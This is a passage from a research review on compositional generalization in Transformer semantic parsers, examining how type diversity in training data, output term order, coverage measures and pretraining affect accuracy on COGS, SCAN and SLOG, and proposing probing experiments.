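Moisio and colleagues propose that the relevant property of the data is type diversity, the number of ways a grammar builds phrases of a given type. *A cat* and *the mice* come from one construction, and *a cat on a mat* comes from another. COGS has only three kinds of noun phrase: names, simple phrases like *a cat*, and phrases with a prepositional modifier, which occur only as objects. Its word classes are much more varied, from 20 verbs that take a clause to about 400 nouns.

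Moisio and colleagues first re-examined the participial phrases from *ReCOGS*, as in *A leaf painting the spaceship froze*. If these phrases help because they put modifiers early in the sentence and the logical form, using them only in subjects should be enough.

| Participial phrases in the training data | Accuracy on modified subjects, own label (%) | Same label as prepositional phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|
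| In subjects and objects | 32.0 | 83.8 |
| In subjects only | 0.2 | 81.8 |

When participial phrases had their own label, they helped only if they also occurred in objects. The order of words and terms cannot explain this result. Moisio and colleagues infer that the parser needs evidence that the two kinds of phrase are interchangeable. Objects can provide this evidence because only they contain both kinds.

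The last column suggests that the labels in the logical form also matter, since the English sentences are the same in both columns and only a label differs. A parser trained on participial subjects may have learned to choose the right head noun in both cases, but still been marked wrong because it wrote the wrong label for *on the table*. Moisio and colleagues do not report which mistakes these parsers made.

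In the main experiment, they added one kind of variety after another to the training data, always leaving prepositional phrases out of subjects. They generated the sentences with Grammatical Framework, a programming language for grammars, and trained 12 small Transformers on each dataset.

| Training data, each row including those above | Modified subjects (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
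| COGS, with 60% more sentences of the same kinds | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Participial phrases in subjects | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Participial phrases in objects | 16.8 | 8.5 |
| Adjectives | 26.0 | 13.7 |
| Relative clauses | 55.4 | 18.2 |
| Plural nouns | 69.3 | 12.7 |
| Seven more verb tenses | 73.3 | 10.2 |
| Two artificial noun-phrase structures | 92.4 | 1.9 |

The first row controls for the size of the dataset. Accuracy was 2.1% with the original number of sentences, so adding more sentences of the same kinds did not help. Adding tenses controls for variety in general, because it adds no variety to the noun phrases. The gain from the tenses was small compared with the variation between runs.

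Participial subjects do more than increase variety, though, because they contradict the nearest-noun rule. In *A dog eating a bone saw a cat*, the dog saw the cat, although *bone* is closer to the verb. Adding participial subjects alone brought accuracy to only 6.2%, so contradicting the rule was not sufficient. Adjectives and plurals place no noun between a subject and its verb, yet accuracy rose by 9 points when Moisio and colleagues added adjectives and by 14 when they added plurals. But every dataset with adjectives also had participial subjects. Adding only adjectives and plurals would show whether variety helps when the training data are still consistent with the nearest-noun rule.

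The final 19 points in the last row may come from the artificial structures' close similarity to prepositional phrases, as well as from the added variety. These structures, such as *the dog a2 a deck*, have an invented word in place of a preposition and their own label in the logical form. The natural additions alone brought accuracy to 73.3%, still far above the starting point.

### Commands, questions and the order of terms

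SCAN allowed Moisio and colleagues to vary diversity more systematically. They held out the verb *jump*, the construction *opposite*, and one way of rearranging three verb phrases, leaving a single simple use of each in the training data. They then added invented verbs and constructions of the same types. One of these works as follows:

```
walk avaa left   →   TURN-LEFT  WALK  TURN-LEFT  TURN-LEFT
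```

Across 120 training sets, accuracy rose from about 0–3% when there was little diversity of the relevant type to 60–90% when there was more. The curves were similar for the verb and the two structures, which is evidence against a general rule that structures are harder than words. However, each structure in this version of SCAN has its own marker word, so a model could treat *opposite* as a word with a complicated meaning. This makes the test close to one of lexical generalization.

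Other kinds of variety had mixed effects. Raising the number of added verb-phrase constructions from 0 to 90 increased accuracy on *jump* from 3% to 14% with 10 added verbs, but reduced it from 93% to 76% with 90 added verbs. The training sets were nearly equal in size, so more constructions meant fewer examples of each.

The gains on SLOG were smaller. Moisio and colleagues left out three types with very deep nesting, because they use unfamiliar variable names, and one that Transformers already handle. On the other 13, average accuracy rose from 27.7% to 47.7%, mostly because of more varied noun phrases. Accuracy rose from nearly zero to about 35% on subjects with prepositional phrases and to around 80% on center embedding at moderate depth, but it reached only 1.8% on subjects with relative clauses.

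Part of the overall gain came from the output format. For *Whom did a boy return a jacket to?*, these two forms have the same meaning (some terms omitted):

```
order of the sentence:   boy(v1) AND return(v0) AND Agent(v0, v1) AND Theme(v0, v2)
                             AND Recipient(v0, ?) AND jacket(v2)

order of the grammar:    boy(v1) AND jacket(v2) AND return(v0) AND Agent(v0, v1)
                             AND Theme(v0, v2) AND Recipient(v0, ?)
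```

In the training questions, whenever the decoder reaches a role before writing the noun that fills it, the answer is the question mark. The first order therefore leads the decoder to write `Theme(v0, ?)`, because the jacket has not appeared yet. Models trained with this order wrote the question mark more than once in 63.2% of such questions, compared with 18.1% for the new order. But with the new order, accuracy on subjects with relative clauses fell back to zero. A study that changes both the sentences and the format therefore needs to test each change separately, as this one did.

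### Coverage and hidden equivalence

A successful data change can also make a test easier without teaching a model to compose. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, using sequences of functions that transform a string of letters. "Direct" models output only the final string, while "step-by-step" models also wrote the result of each function.

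Two different sequences of functions can produce the same result. For example, sorting a string doesn't change its most frequent letter, so *sort, then take the most frequent letter* is equivalent to the reverse order. A model that has learned one sequence can answer the other without combining anything new. The direct models scored 4% when no test sequence had even a weak equivalent in training, and 70% when all of them did. When the functions replaced each letter according to a random table, no sequences were equivalent, and direct models scored zero on new sequences of two to six functions. Step-by-step models remained almost perfect.

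The closest parallel in COGS is giving participial and prepositional phrases the same label, which effectively adds modified subjects to the training data. The artificial structures help less directly because their labels differ.

Pruthi and colleagues also measured module coverage, meaning how far each function occurs in the same positions and next to the same functions in training and testing. For positions, they used this average over the k places in a sequence:

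```
D  =  (1/k) Σ_j Σ_t  P_test(t in place j) · log [ P_test(t in place j) / P_train(t in place j) ]
```

D is zero when each function t appears in each position equally often in the training and test sets. Accuracy fell steadily as D grew, including for step-by-step models. But if prepositional modification counts as a module, D is infinite for modified subjects because P_train is zero for that combination. D stayed infinite in every row of the table of noun-phrase additions, even as accuracy rose from 1.7% to 92.4%. Measuring coverage of exact combinations therefore leaves out the effect of training on similar constructions.

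Compound divergence, a common measure of how differently training and test data combine their basic parts, does not always predict accuracy. Keysers and others found in 2020 that accuracy fell as divergence rose, but in the SCAN experiments of Moisio and colleagues the two rose together. Adding new constructions to the training set makes that set less like the test set overall, even when the additions help the model generalize.

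Wei attributed the errors of the SLOG parser with learned combination steps to operations missing from the training data. The parser's 41.4% on questions with modified noun phrases was an average of six sentence patterns with perfect scores and four with zero, and Wei says the four that failed all required such operations. This explanation is convincing for modified subjects, since modifiers in the training data occur only after the verb. It is doubtful for questions, because Wei says that SLOG has the same training set as COGS, with no questions or relative clauses, but SLOG has 32,755 training examples to COGS's 24,155, and Moisio and colleagues quote questions such as *What did Emma eat?* from it.

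The letter experiments suggest a limit to explanations based on data alone. The direct models failed on random letter tables even though their training covered every function, and 12-layer networks showed similar trends to three-layer ones. But the experiments used sequences of functions rather than sentences, and Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that their results extend to tree-like structures. A logical form also represents each relation separately, which arguably makes semantic parsing more like their step-by-step task.

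### Models that have already met the structure

Pretraining changes the training data on a scale that researchers cannot easily control. A COGS training set may contain *hedgehog* only as a subject, but the web text used for pretraining includes sentences about people seeing, feeding and photographing hedgehogs. To measure the effect, Kim and others in 2022 replaced the test words with items that were new to the pretrained model. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended this experiment and confirmed that the accuracy of pretrained models dropped sharply, while that of models trained from scratch did not.

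Earlier exposure probably contributed to the original scores, but the size of the drop may exaggerate how much, because a pretrained model has no useful vector for an invented word and has to learn one from a small dataset. Using invented words also cannot remove earlier exposure to structures, since a sentence with invented nouns can still have a modified subject.

Pretraining can help even without exposure to English. In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) found that models pretrained only on other languages, or only on program code, generalized significantly better on COGS and SCAN than models trained from scratch. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made generalization worse. Other languages also have modified subjects, and code has nested phrases, so these models may have learned something about structure that carried over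 to English. Exposure is also not sufficient, because T5's pretraining data contained many modified subjects and the model still scored 0.8% on those in SLOG.

A cleaner test would remove a construction from the pretraining text. Misra and Mahowald did this in 2024 with phrases like *a beautiful five days*. According to Moisio and colleagues, related phrases such as *the beautiful five days* helped models generalize to the removed construction. This resembles the effect of type diversity, although the two kinds of phrase are very similar.

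Published SLOG scores for large models are out of date. In July 2026, Wei still compared new parsers with T5 and LLaMA results from 2023. On COGS, the prompted model from 2022 had already come close to a perfect score. No COGS or SLOG scores seem to be available for the strongest models of 2026.

Newer work that uses COGS has other aims. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on COGS, SCAN and two other semantic parsing benchmarks. The comparison changes the training method but keeps the training sentences the same.

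Even a perfect score from a current model would leave the question about missing structures open. *COGITAO* (2025), a framework for testing composition in visual puzzles, points out that nobody can judge such models against a specific training distribution while their training data are secret. One alternative is to create the structure at test time. *RELIC* (2025) tests whether a language model can tell if a newly generated grammar, given in the prompt, produces a particular string. As the task became more complex, the models switched from following the rules to using shallow heuristics. But RELIC gives the model explicit rules, whereas a COGS parser has to infer them from examples.

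### What remains of the case against the architecture

*Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) used a hand-written program to show that a Transformer could represent a solution. Moisio and colleagues then showed that small Transformers can learn to parse modified subjects from examples that contain none, so the claim that Transformers cannot generalize structurally is too strong. They used the same hyperparameters as the *ReCOGS* experiments, in which Transformers had scored zero on the original data. Their models also had ordinary decoders, so Yao and Koller's results with BART and T5 cannot be due to a weakness that all such decoders share.

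Kim and Linzen concluded that structures are harder to compose than words. That still fits their results but may not be true of Transformers in general, because COGS has hundreds of nouns and only three kinds of noun phrase.

Architecture still matters, since LeAR and the AM-Parser parsed most modified subjects correctly after training on the original data, whereas a Transformer seems to need more varied examples. The difference is therefore better described as how much evidence each model needs. The experiments with added variety also did not test very deep nesting, and the results for relative clauses on subjects show that even a varied training set is not always enough.

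### Measuring what the new data changed

Moisio and colleagues measured only the parser's outputs, so their experiments do not show what it learned. The encoder may have begun to mark modifiers the same way before and after the verb. Or it may have kept separate codes, and the decoder may have learned from participial subjects to use the one for subjects.

A role probe could help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would train it only on modified objects and test it on modified subjects, using a parser from each row of the table. The probe's accuracy should rise along with the parser's if the encoder has developed a shared code, and stay low if the codes are still separate. The nouns would need to be at matched distances from the verb, as in other probing tests.

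Erasing information from a model can test whether the model uses it. With the original kind of training data, erasing information about modified direct objects raised the accuracy of Kumon and Yanaka's subnetworks on modified subjects. If varied training produces a shared representation of modified objects and subjects that the decoder relies on, the same erasure should lower accuracy instead. Researchers could apply the test to whole parsers, because a drop in accuracy would be measurable in a parser that gets most modified subjects right.

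Such parsers would also make interchange interventions easier by supplying correctly parsed source sentences, which are scarce in failing models. The dataset with relative clauses may be especially useful because accuracy varied widely between runs, averaging 55.4% with a standard deviation of 18.2 points. Comparing a successful run with a less successful one would hold the architecture and data fixed, so any internal difference would be due to the random seed.

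Nobody seems to have published these measurements for modified subjects. The closest result in semantic parsing is Kumon and Yanaka's experiment with relative clauses, where erasing syntactic information removed most of the gain on indirect objects. Studies of other tasks show that such comparisons are possible. One, *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information in Large Language Models* (2026), tracked structural information during training on sentences built from grammatical transformations. The emergence of this information correlated with success on complex reasoning tasks, but the ability to combine learned structures at test time remained limited.

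*Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) changed the examples in a model's input. The model had to compute double exponentials, and some inputs began with examples of the single exponentials that make them up. With those examples, the model was more likely to represent the intermediate values and to solve the task by composition. Evidence like this, which links a change in data to a change inside the model, is still missing for the burning cake example.
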